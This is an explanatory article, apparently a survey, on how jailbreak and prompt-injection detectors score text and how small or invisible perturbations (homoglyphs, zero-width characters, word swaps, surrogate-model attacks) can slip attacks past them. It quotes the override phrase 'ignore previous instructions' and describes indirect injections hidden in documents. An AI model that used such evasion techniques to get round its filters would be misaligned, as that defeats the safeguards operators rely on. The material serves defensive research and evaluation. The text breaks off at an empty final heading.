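# Imperceptible adversarial inputs and the blind spots of jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors

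## What prompt detectors do and how their errors are counted

A prompt detector is a program that examines text on its way to a language model and classifies it as an attack or as harmless. It can be a list of suspicious phrases, a small neural network or a second language model. Developers place detectors in front of chatbots, email assistants and agents (language models that call tools such as a calendar or a payment system). The language model behind the detector, here called the protected model, cannot reliably tell instructions from data. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many security weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that instructions and data arrive through the same channel. Anyone who can write the data can therefore try to give instructions.

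Detectors sometimes block harmless text and sometimes let attacks through. Some of the attacks they let through differ from a blocked attack only by a perturbation, a small change that preserves the meaning and that a human reader may not notice. An attack that the detector classifies as harmless is an evasion, even if the attack later fails.

### Jailbreaks, direct injections and indirect injections

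NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user that aims to get around restrictions on a model's output. In a mild example, a developer has trained a homework helper never to give away quiz answers, and a pupil asks it to play a careless quizmaster who reveals them.

In a direct injection, the attacker types a prompt containing an instruction that competes with the developer's. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of a translation app whose user tells it to disregard its directions and produce a silly phrase.

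In an indirect injection, the attacker hides an instruction in a document, email, web page or tool output that the model later processes on someone else's behalf. For example, a recipe page might contain an instruction for AI assistants to end their summaries with a limerick about soup, and a user who asks for a summary would get the limerick without knowing why. NIST notes that the attacker is a third party and that the user is often the one harmed.

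Sources disagree about whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. The security foundation OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* classes it as one, while IBM treats the two as different techniques. The programmer Willison (2024) complained that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The disagreement affects how detectors' training examples are labeled. The first version of Prompt Guard, Meta's open detector, had a separate label for injections. Meta dropped that label from the second version because it was too broad to be useful, according to the model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*. The second version's "malicious" label covers only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. A line that requests a limerick without overriding any instructions arguably falls outside that definition, even when it is an indirect injection.

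Detecting plainly harmful requests is a different task from detecting jailbreaks. *Llama Guard*, another Meta classifier, screens for harmful content. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that, in a comparison on about 105,000 samples, Llama Guard flagged 97.4% of harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged 36.7% of the harmful requests and 48.5% of the jailbreaks. How well either classifier suits a deployment depends on which of the two it is meant to stop.

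### From text to verdict

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) follows an agent whose user wants to change a password and pay a bill. The task comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent work. The password tool returns a one-line record with the message "Password updated." The detector receives this record as a string of text before it enters the agent's context.

A tokeniser cuts the string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Many detectors accept only a limited number of tokens at once. Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512, and Meta advises developers to split longer texts into segments and scan them in parallel.

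The neural network then computes two numbers from the token sequence, one for the label "attack" and one for the label "harmless". Call them *a* and *h*. A standard formula, the softmax, converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eʰ)

If *a* is 2 and *h* is −1, the score is about 0.95. In Meta's developer documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the text "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and an open demand to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000. The formula does not guarantee that one in twenty texts with a score of 0.05 is an attack, even though the score looks like a probability. Scores that do match the frequency of attacks in this way are called calibrated.

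Finally, the detector compares p with a threshold, *t*. It blocks the text if p is at or above *t* and otherwise passes it unchanged to the protected model. PIGuard, an open detector from 2025, gave the password confirmation a score of 1.00. A deployment that drops blocked outputs would therefore withhold the confirmation from the agent, and one that halts and asks a human would interrupt the work. Liu counts the task as blocked in both cases, even though there was no attack.

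Testers set the threshold differently. Many detectors come with a default of 0.5. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, instead set each detector's threshold so that about 1% of a collection of harmless direct prompts would score above it. This put the threshold at 0.004 for Prompt Guard 2 and 0.028 for a detector from the security company ProtectAI. A text that Prompt Guard 2 scores at 0.02 would pass at its default threshold but be flagged at Biswas's.

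In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) used a third rule, choosing the threshold that gave the best F1 (a combined accuracy measure, defined below) on a validation set. When they trained the same network with five different random seeds, the rule produced thresholds from 0.01 to 0.904. A raw score therefore means little unless the reader knows which detector produced it and what threshold that detector uses.

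### Families of detectors

Keyword rules are the simplest detectors. Shire and Kim wrote one that looks for phrases that override instructions, requests for the developer's hidden instructions, invitations to adopt a persona, and signs of encoded text. It blocks any text that matches at least one pattern. Such a rule produces no graded score, so an operator has no threshold to adjust and can only edit the patterns. Anyone can see why it blocked a text, but it can also block a security manual that contains the same phrases as an attack.

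Other detectors convert the text into a list of numbers and train a simple classifier on the list. In an older version, which Shire and Kim also tested, the numbers record how often each word and two-word phrase occurs, with more weight for rare ones. Logistic regression then learns a weight for each number and adds up the weighted numbers to produce the score. Classifiers on embeddings can be just as simple, but they replace the word counts with an embedding, the output of a neural network that places texts of similar meaning close together.

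Most of the fifteen released detectors in Liu's comparison are fine-tuned classifiers built on pre-trained networks, typically encoders. An encoder represents each token using the tokens before and after it. A developer takes a pre-trained encoder, adds an output that classifies text as an attack or harmless, and continues training on labelled examples of both. ProtectAI's detector and Prompt Guard 2 are examples. They are small by current standards, and speed is much of their appeal. Meta reports that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model processes 512 tokens in 92 milliseconds on a data-centre chip and the smaller one in 19, which is fast enough to check every tool output.

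A general-purpose language model can also serve as a judge. Biswas asked one whether an input contained a prompt injection and scored the input by the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the next token. Liu gave two such judges the user's request, which detectors that receive only the tool output lack, and asked whether the tool output was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for.

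However, the wording of the question matters a great deal. *When Benchmarks Lie* compares four wordings for one judge. The share of indirect injections it caught ranged from 11% to 93%, but the wording that caught the most also blocked 18.9% of harmless texts, compared with 1.4% for the wording that caught the fewest. Part of the apparent gain therefore came from blocking more text of every kind.

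Activation probes are small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input instead of the text. Activations are the thousands of intermediate values the model computes as it processes the text. The probe in *When Benchmarks Lie* is a logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. On datasets left out of its training, it caught 71.2% of jailbreaks at a threshold of 0.5 and 59.5% at a threshold of 0.9.

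### Counting the errors

As that last pair of figures shows, raising any scored detector's threshold makes it flag less harmless text but miss more attacks. Describing this tradeoff takes at least two numbers, which can be defined using a hypothetical test of 1,000 texts.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless texts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The false-negative rate is the share of attacks that the detector misses. If it misses 20 of 100 attacks, the rate is 20%. Recall is the share it catches, 80% in this example, so recall and the false-negative rate always add up to 100%. Many papers call recall the true-positive rate or the detection rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector blocks. If it blocks 45 of 900 harmless texts, the rate is 5%.

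F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of blocked texts that really were attacks. Here the detector blocked 125 texts and 80 of them were attacks, so precision is 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71

F1 can be misleading for this purpose because it depends on the proportion of attacks in the test. With the same 80% recall and 5% false-positive rate, the invented detector's F1 rises to about 0.87 if 53% of the texts are attacks, the proportion in Shire and Kim's main test set. If the test instead has 100 attacks among 100,000 texts, which is closer to the traffic of an ordinary application, the same detector catches 80 attacks but blocks 4,995 harmless texts, and its F1 falls to about 0.03.

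Liu argues for testing at a low false-positive rate because of the same imbalance. An agent's detector checks far more harmless tool outputs than injected ones, so Liu reports recall at the threshold where it blocks only 1% of harmless outputs. Even 1% can be a problem, because one agent task involves several tool outputs and a single false alarm is enough to spoil it.

A false-positive rate also depends on the harmless texts used to measure it. Biswas set the larger Prompt Guard 2 model to block 1% of harmless direct prompts. At the same threshold, it blocked 14.5% of harmless emails and tables. Blocking harmless text because it resembles an attack is called over-defence.

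The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless texts, without fixing a threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, with ties counted as half. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes this ranking view from the deployment view, in which a detector has to block or allow each text under a limit on false positives.

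A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks at a low false-positive rate. On Meta's own private test, the first version of Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate was only 21.2%. This is possible because false-positive rates between 0 and 1% take up one hundredth of the width of the ROC plot, so a detector that caught nothing in that range could still reach an AUC of 0.99. The second version raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate to 97.5%, but its AUC rose by only 0.011, to 0.998.

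### Evasion is not compromise

All of these measures cover only the detector. Compromise is a separate event, in which the protected model receives the attack and does what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is normally the share of attacks that end in compromise, but the definition varies between papers. Shire and Kim, for example, define attack success as evading the detector and do not test the protected model.

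Biswas measured both on the same 210 indirect injections in emails and tables. To find out which ones worked, Biswas asked two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, to summarise each document with no other defence in place. Biswas used simple checks on the output to determine whether the model had followed the injected instruction, and another language model as judge where such checks weren't enough. Biswas also ran the models on the clean documents and subtracted the rate at which they showed the same behaviour without an injection.

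ProtectAI's detector missed 143 of the 210 attacks, a false-negative rate of 68%. The 7B model obeyed 41% of all the attacks when it received them. It obeyed 38% of the 143 that the detector missed, so about 26% of all the attacks both got past the detector and worked. Testing the detector and the model separately would give the 68% and the 41% but not the 26%, which also depends on whether the detector tends to miss stronger or weaker attacks. In this test, the success rates of missed and caught attacks did not differ significantly for any detector with either model. Protecting a different model could easily change the 41% and the 26% without changing the 68%.

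Detectors are trained to recognize attempted attacks, not to predict whether they will compromise a model. Meta, for example, labels a text malicious if it contains an attempt to override instructions, even one unlikely to succeed. Missing a weak attack therefore counts as an error even if no harm follows. This way of counting matters especially for perturbed attacks. A change that lowers the detector's score may also garble the instruction for the protected model, but a test of the detector alone would still record an evasion.

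A low attack success rate for a whole system also does not show that its detector is accurate. The detector may catch almost nothing while the model behind it ignores injected instructions, or it may block nearly everything, including harmless text. Shire and Kim therefore test the detector in isolation, where they can measure both false negatives and false positives. If blocked text never reaches the model, an attack must evade the detector to succeed, so the false-negative rate on a set of attacks is the upper limit on the share of them that can succeed.

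The ceiling applies only to the attacks in the set. Shire and Kim, like Liu, used fixed collections of attacks that had not been adapted to the detector under test. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker changes the attacks in response to the detector, so Liu treats the detection rates in *Passing the Test You Trained On* as upper bounds.

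## Why small changes can flip a classifier's decision

Attackers were adapting their messages to evade classifiers long before developers put detectors in front of language models. Researchers first studied the problem in spam filters and later worked out most of the theory on images.

### From spam filters to image classifiers

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) traces the research to spam-filtering studies by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and Lowd and Meek in 2005. Many filters of that time were linear, meaning that they gave each word a weight and added up the weights. Spammers responded by disguising the words that counted against them and adding words common in ordinary mail.

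In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) extended the problem to nonlinear classifiers such as neural networks. They tested detectors of malicious PDF files that counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. The simulated attacker could add keywords but not remove any, because removing an embedded object can corrupt the file. With the false-positive rate fixed at 0.5%, a linear classifier missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions.

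The neural networks looked much more robust at first. Their scores barely changed far from the decision boundary, so the search for a lower-scoring file stopped early. When Biggio and colleagues steered the search towards files that resembled harmless ones, the networks missed many more attacks. The early result came more from a weak search than from a strong classifier, and it is easy to make the same mistake when testing a prompt detector.

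In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that for every image and every image classifier they tried, they found a barely visible change that made the classifier mislabel the image. They called the altered images adversarial examples. In a test on handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 raised one network's error rate from under 2% to 100%. Random noise was far less effective. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

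A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that the search could take very little computation. One calculation per image was enough to make a simple digit classifier wrong on 99.9% of test images, although people could still read the digits easily. Researchers have tried many times to fix the problem, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still describe it as unsolved and judge neural networks to be far less robust than human vision.

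### The evasion problem, stated formally

Let x be an attack that a detector blocks, s(x) its score and t the threshold. An evasion by perturbation is another text, x′, that meets three conditions:

s(x′) < t

d(x, x′) ≤ B

x′ has the same meaning as x

Here d is a measure of the distance between two texts, and B is the budget, the largest distance that the tester allows.

An input evades the classifier when its score falls below the threshold. Biggio and colleagues gave their simulated attacker the harder goal of finding the lowest possible score within a limit on how much it could change the input. They reasoned that an attacker would want a safety margin, because an operator could catch an attack that scored just below the threshold by lowering the threshold slightly.

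The budget limits the effort or damage a change can involve. In spam filtering, it might be the number of words a spammer can alter before the message stops making sense. Without a budget, the condition on the score would be trivial to meet, since an attacker could replace the whole attack with a harmless sentence. However, the budget is the tester's assumption, and real attackers may exceed it.

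Keeping the changes to an image small enough usually preserves its meaning. Changing each pixel by less than a camera can record will not turn a cat into a dog. But in text, adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while a complete rewording can leave its meaning intact. Testers therefore need to check meaning separately and decide how to measure the size of a change.

The robustness radius of x is the smallest distance at which an evasion exists:

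r(x) = min d(x, x′), over every x′ that scores below t and keeps the meaning of x

If the radius is larger than the budget, no allowed change can flip the decision. Szegedy and colleagues studied this problem for images, looking for the smallest change that gives an image a chosen wrong label. They could only approximate that change, because computing it exactly is hard when the classifier is a neural network.

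Researchers usually report a classifier's robust accuracy on a test set of images, which is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Testers cannot try every perturbation, so they run several strong attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where those failed.

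A lower bound on the radius requires a limit on how quickly the score can change. Suppose that s never changes by more than L for each unit of distance. A constant with this property is called a Lipschitz constant, and it gives

r(x) ≥ (s(x) − t) / L

If a detector blocks any input that scores 0.5 or more, and changing one word can never move the score by more than 0.1, an attack that scores 0.9 will still be blocked after any four one-word changes. Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper limits on how much each layer of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, can magnify a change in its input. Multiplying the limits for the eight main layers gives about 790,000, which is far too large to guarantee anything useful. They note that a small enough limit would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

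### Why text is harder to search than pixels

The gradient gives the rate at which the classifier's score changes with each input value. An attacker who can compute it knows whether to brighten or darken each pixel, and can then lower the score through a series of tiny steps.

Words cannot be altered by arbitrarily small amounts. The tokeniser's numbers are only labels, so token 501 need not resemble token 502. The network converts tokens into embeddings, which do vary smoothly, but most points between two embeddings correspond to no token, so the gradient may point towards a word that does not exist. Biggio and colleagues describe the same difficulty for discrete inputs in general. A gradient search passes through inputs that cannot occur, and scoring every possible neighbour instead takes many queries.

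The number of candidates also grows quickly with the number of words changed. In a 20-word text with ten acceptable substitutes for each word, there are 200 ways to change one word, 19,000 ways to change two and about 1.55 billion ways to change five. Most combinations will read badly or alter the meaning, so someone has to check the ones that lower the score.

Text detectors are still vulnerable. The gradient can help an attacker rank candidate word replacements, and only one of them has to work. Replacing a word also changes the input far more than slightly adjusting a pixel does, so a single replacement can change the detector's score substantially.

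### A detector that adds up words

A toy detector shows why two attacks with the same score can differ in robustness. The detector sums the weights of the suspicious words in a text, adds a bias of −1.5, and flags the text only if the result is above 0.

One text contains three suspicious words with weights of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. The weights add up to 4.0, so the score is 2.5. Another text contains eight suspicious words with a weight of 0.5 each, and its score is also 2.5. Suppose each change can cancel the weight of one word and has no other effect. The table shows what happens if the attacker always cancels the largest remaining weight.

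| Words cancelled | Score of the three-word text | Score of the eight-word text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | – | 0.5 |
| 5 | – | 0.0 |

Flipping the decision takes at least two changes to the three-word text and at least five to the eight-word text. These minimums are the robustness radii if distance is measured as the number of changes. The score alone does not show this difference. A decision that relies on a few features is fragile because an attacker can remove most of the evidence by removing those features.

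Spreading the evidence over more words does not help against every kind of change. If an attacker could weaken all the words at once, the two texts would be equally vulnerable, since cutting every weight by 62.5% takes 2.5 off both scores. The same is true of the spammers' trick of adding words with negative weights. Three additions with a weight of −1.0 each would bring either score down to −0.5. Biggio and colleagues saw this happen with the linear PDF classifier. Their search added the keyword that counted most strongly towards "harmless" until that keyword's count reached a cap, then moved on to the next one.

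The eight-word text also loses its advantage if one change can cancel the effect of several words at once. That could easily happen in a real detector if all eight words belong to one stock phrase. The difficulty of flipping a decision depends on how many independent pieces of evidence support it.

### Why trained classifiers are sensitive to small changes

The toy detector is fragile because its weights are concentrated. Image classifiers are also fragile, even though they combine thousands of pixel values. Early researchers attributed this to the extreme nonlinearity of neural networks, perhaps together with overfitting, which means learning chance features of the training set. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be very rare but so densely scattered that almost every normal image has one nearby.

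Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are too linear. For a linear classifier with weights w, a perturbation η changes the score by the weighted sum of its parts:

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose the image has n values, each value can change by at most ε, and the weights have an average size of m. If every value moves in the direction that helps the attacker, the score changes by εmn. With ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01, the score changes by only 0.007 for an input of 100 values, but by about 10.5 for an image of 150,528 values, a common size. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. In the larger image, they would typically move the score by about 0.03 if all the weights were equally large. This fits the finding that networks tolerate heavy noise but not tiny, well-chosen changes.

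Designers build many neural networks from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a perturbation calculated as if the network were linear should therefore make it misclassify inputs, and their tests confirmed this. They also tested a radial basis function network, which gives confident answers only close to patterns it has learned. It misclassified 55.4% of the perturbed digits, compared with 99.9% for the simple linear classifier, and its average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%. They had trouble training deeper versions of this more resistant network, though.

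Linearity explains how many small changes add up, but not why training gives weight to features that are so easy to change. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that those features are useful. They define a feature f as a function that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

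E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst allowed change δ:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a small change to the input can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for getting labels right, so it does not favor a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

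In the main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features carry real information. They took training images from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, and perturbed each one slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class. They then relabelled each image with that class, so the new training set looked completely mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images.

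When Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the normal test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. The perturbations may have added some robust information about the new class to the images, which Goh, in a published response, found could account for a small part of the accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a stricter version in which they gave every class one fixed wrong label, such as labeling all dogs as cats. The visible features now pointed to the wrong answer, but the network still reached 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. The network must have learned something from the perturbations that also predicts the class of normal images.

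In another experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that a robust classifier used. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier that was both fairly accurate and fairly robust. This suggests that the vulnerability to small changes comes partly from the data, and that ordinary training can produce a robust classifier if the data contain few other useful features. But rebuilding the images required a classifier that was already robust, so the experiment is more useful for explaining the vulnerability than for fixing it.

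According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), research groups that had been sceptical of these findings later replicated and extended them. These results do not show that non-robust features are the only cause, and Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not use such features.

A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Each feature then slightly activates others. This does little harm on normal inputs, where few features are active together, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features a little and produce a large error in one of them. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this explanation in toy networks that store 100 features in 20 dimensions.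 More superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and training them on adversarial examples reduced the superposition. In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this account to non-robust features. In a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, training on adversarial examples made the network drop all 70 weak features and keep the strong ones. At two of the four settings, ordinary training dropped none. But Elimadi made the strong features 30 times as large as the weak ones and counted the weak ones as non-robust from the start. The experiment shows that adversarial training discards features that a small change can swamp, and it is much weaker evidence about the subtler features in real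 images.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They estimated how many independent directions the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class extends in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while natural images of a class extend in only about 20. A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every image, including images of other classes. Across 18 networks, smaller sets correlated with higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust networks assigned vast numbers of meaningless images to each class.

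These explanations are partly compatible. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that researchers generally recognize several contributing causes. Linearity can explain how small changes add up, while the other explanations address which changes matter.

Most of the evidence comes from images, so applying it to text detectors requires some caution. An attacker cannot adjust every word by a tiny amount, which weakens the argument from linearity. The idea of non-robust features applies to text more easily. A phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" may be an excellent sign of an attack in ordinary traffic and still be easy to reword. Such a feature differs from a shortcut, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general. A detector can depend on both, and collecting more representative data would remove only the shortcuts.

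### What weights, scores and verdicts give away

How easily an attacker can evade a detector depends on their access to it. With white-box access, the attacker has the detector's weights and can compute gradients. Anyone who downloads an open detector has this access. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit texts and see the verdict, and sometimes the score.

In the toy example's three-word text, someone with the weights can see immediately that two words contribute most of the score. Someone who sees only scores can discover this by experiment, since cancelling the heaviest word lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.5. Someone who sees only verdicts learns much less, because the detector still blocks the text after any single change. An application that returns only a verdict reveals less per query, although a patient attacker can make many queries.

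Keeping the weights secret does not remove the risk. Biggio and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the target classifier's type and features, but not its weights or training data. The attacker collected 100 files, labelled them with the target's outputs and trained a substitute classifier, called a surrogate, on them. Evasions developed on the surrogate fooled the target only slightly less often than those developed with full knowledge of the target, even though the surrogate had learned from one fifth as many files. Training the surrogate on the correct labels worked about as well, because the target classified almost all of the files correctly.

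According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), attackers can also attack classifiers that lack a usable gradient, such as decision trees, by using a surrogate model that has one. So if gradient-based attacks fail on a rule-based detector, that does not show the detector is robust.

### Why errors transfer between models

A surrogate is useful only because evasions developed on one model often work on another, a property called transferability. Szegedy and colleagues measured it on handwritten digits. They split 60,000 training images in half, trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other, and then perturbed test images to fool the first network.

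The smallest changes that completely fooled one network transferred poorly to others. A second network trained on the same half of the data misclassified 26.2% of the altered images. A network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When the researchers made the changes about 40% larger on average, these error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size still caused errors on under 3% of images. An attacker who makes changes larger than the minimum needed to fool one model therefore has a better chance of fooling an unknown one.

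Goodfellow and colleagues explain transfer through linearity. Models that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar weights, so a change that fools one model will often fool another. To test this, they compared a deep network's mistakes on perturbed images with those of two other models. When an image fooled both the deep network and a simple linear classifier, the two made the same wrong choice 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and a radial basis function network, the figure was 54.3%. They concluded that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer but does not account for all of it.

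Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer between models because models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same non-robust features. They trained five types of network on the relabelled images from their main experiment. The types that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the original adversarial examples. Architecture may matter too, since *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites findings that similar architectures have similar perturbations.

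Accuracy alone may make it unavoidable that classifiers share some adversarial perturbations. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves that, under certain assumptions about how the data are generated, two accurate classifiers are likely to be fooled by some of the same perturbations. If each classifier is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, the guaranteed probability that some perturbation fools both is only 4 percentage points lower than it is for a single classifier. Real prompts may not satisfy those assumptions, so the theorem doesn't predict how often prompt detectors share perturbations.

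Shared errors limit what an operator gains by combining similar models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on the same digits and combined their outputs. The networks differed only in their random starting conditions and the order of the training data. The combined model misclassified 91.1% of inputs perturbed to fool the whole group, and 87.9% of inputs perturbed to fool just one member. A second prompt detector is likely to help more if it uses different evidence from the first, which is harder to achieve when both start from similar pre-trained encoders and learn from the same attack datasets.

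## What imperceptible means for text

A change to an image is imperceptible if it is too small for people to notice. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) points out that this idea has no clear counterpart in text, because two different sequences of words never look exactly the same. However, a computer can store the same visible words in several ways, and a detector may score each version differently. People have therefore used "imperceptible" both for changes of encoding, which nobody can see on a screen, and for changes of wording, which readers could notice but supposedly don't.

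### One text, three readers

Suppose an AI assistant summarises an email. The recipient sees the email as shapes on a screen, while the detector and the protected model receive it as tokens. The detector and the model usually have different tokenisers, which divide the same email into different tokens.

A perturbation helps an attacker if it lowers the detector's score below the threshold while the protected model still recovers the meaning. Protected models are often much larger than detectors and have learned from far more text, including misspelled and badly encoded text. They can often work out a damaged word from its context, which a small detector that has learned to associate attacks with particular tokens may not be able to do.

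The same invisible change can affect two models very differently. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a document. Like prompt detectors, these turn text into tokens and compare a score with a threshold. One of them calculates how probable a document's words are according to a language model that the user chooses. Shill and Nandi set the threshold so that this detector would flag 1% of human-written documents, then inserted invisible characters into those documents. The detector flagged 2% of the altered documents when it used one language model and 99.9% when it used another.

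Two other detectors in the study were fine-tuned classifiers, the type most similar to prompt detectors, and they failed in the opposite direction. Each caught a little under a quarter of machine-written documents before the change and almost none afterwards. Prompt detectors also have trouble with disguised text. *DecipherGuard* (2025) calls vulnerability to obfuscation a key limitation of Llama Guard.

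### Code points, glyphs and tokens

Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, assigns each character a number called a code point. Fonts turn code points into glyphs, the shapes that people see. Different sequences of code points can produce the same glyphs.

As a harmless example, software can store the é in "café" either as a single Unicode code point or as the letter e followed by a separate accent.

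| | é as one code point | e plus a separate accent |
|---|---|---|
| On screen | café | café |
| Code points | 4 | 5 |
| Bytes in UTF-8, the usual storage format | 5 | 6 |

Different letters can also share a glyph. The Latin a (U+0061) and the Cyrillic а (U+0430) are separate code points, but most fonts draw them identically. These characters are called confusables or homoglyphs. Other code points have no glyph of their own. The zero-width non-joiner, for example, takes up no space and keeps neighbouring letters from joining in scripts such as Persian. The Unicode Consortium's technical standard *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) notes that a machine can easily distinguish strings that people may find very hard to tell apart.

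These differences start to matter at the tokeniser. Most language models use subword tokenisers, which have dedicated tokens for strings that occurred often in a large collection of text. A common word usually becomes one token. The tokeniser splits rarer words into fragments, and it may reduce an unfamiliar character to its individual bytes or to a generic "unknown" token.

Changing one code point can therefore replace a familiar token with several fragments that rarely occurred together in the training data. The network still scores them, but little in its training would have taught it to score them like the ordinary spelling. The toy detector that adds up word weights would give a suspicious word no weight if the altered spelling no longer matched the entry in its list. A neural network may recover some of the meaning from the surrounding words, but how much depends on its training.

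*TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokeniser affects language models, distinguishes tokenisers that first convert text to a standard encoding from those that process the characters as they arrive. Without conversion, a vocabulary can contain two tokens for é that look the same but consist of different bytes. If only one of the detector and the protected model has a tokeniser that converts text, an encoding change removed by that tokeniser may still reach the other model.

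### Measuring the size of a change

The formal definition of an evasion doesn't specify how to measure the distance between the original and the altered text. Morris and colleagues group the possible requirements into four kinds: the altered text should keep its meaning, stay grammatical, share enough characters with the original, and not look modified. Not every situation calls for all four. In one of their examples, people who download a pirated document know it has been altered but don't mind as long as they can understand it.

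Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements of single characters needed to turn one text into another. It is easy to compute, but it is a poor guide to changes in meaning. Changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" takes only four replacements, while a faithful paraphrase may take hundreds. Edit distance can also be large for two texts that look the same. Shill and Nandi used a related measure, the overlap between the three-character sequences of two texts. Paraphrased documents had an overlap of 0.504 with the originals, while documents with invisible characters had an overlap of 0.000, so by this measure the invisible changes were larger than the paraphrases.

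Embedding similarity is meant to capture meaning. The tester computes the cosine of the angle between u and v, the embeddings of two words or sentences:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A value of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. The tester has to choose a minimum similarity, since the formula gives no natural cutoff. One word-replacement method that Morris and colleagues examined accepted words with a similarity of only 0.5. It changed a film review's "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which reverses the criticism. The network that produces the embeddings also has a tokeniser, so an unusual encoding can distort the similarity score.

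Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. For n tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the earlier ones, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Clumsy replacements often raise perplexity, but a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning may have a low perplexity, and harmless program code or a list of names may have a high one. Invisible changes can even make a text appear more ordinary. In Shill and Nandi's experiment, invisible characters raised the average log-probability per token, probably because repeated ones are easy to predict. The increase was large enough that a detector using this average flagged 98% of human-written documents as machine-written. The same change would lower the documents' perplexity, so a filter that checks only for high perplexity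 would not detect it.

Human judgement comes closest to measuring whether a change is imperceptible, but it is slow and depends on how testers word the question. Morris and colleagues warn against asking whether two texts are "similar". People tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if one changed word alters the meaning. Asking whether the changes preserve the meaning avoids part of this problem.

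### Whether people notice changed words

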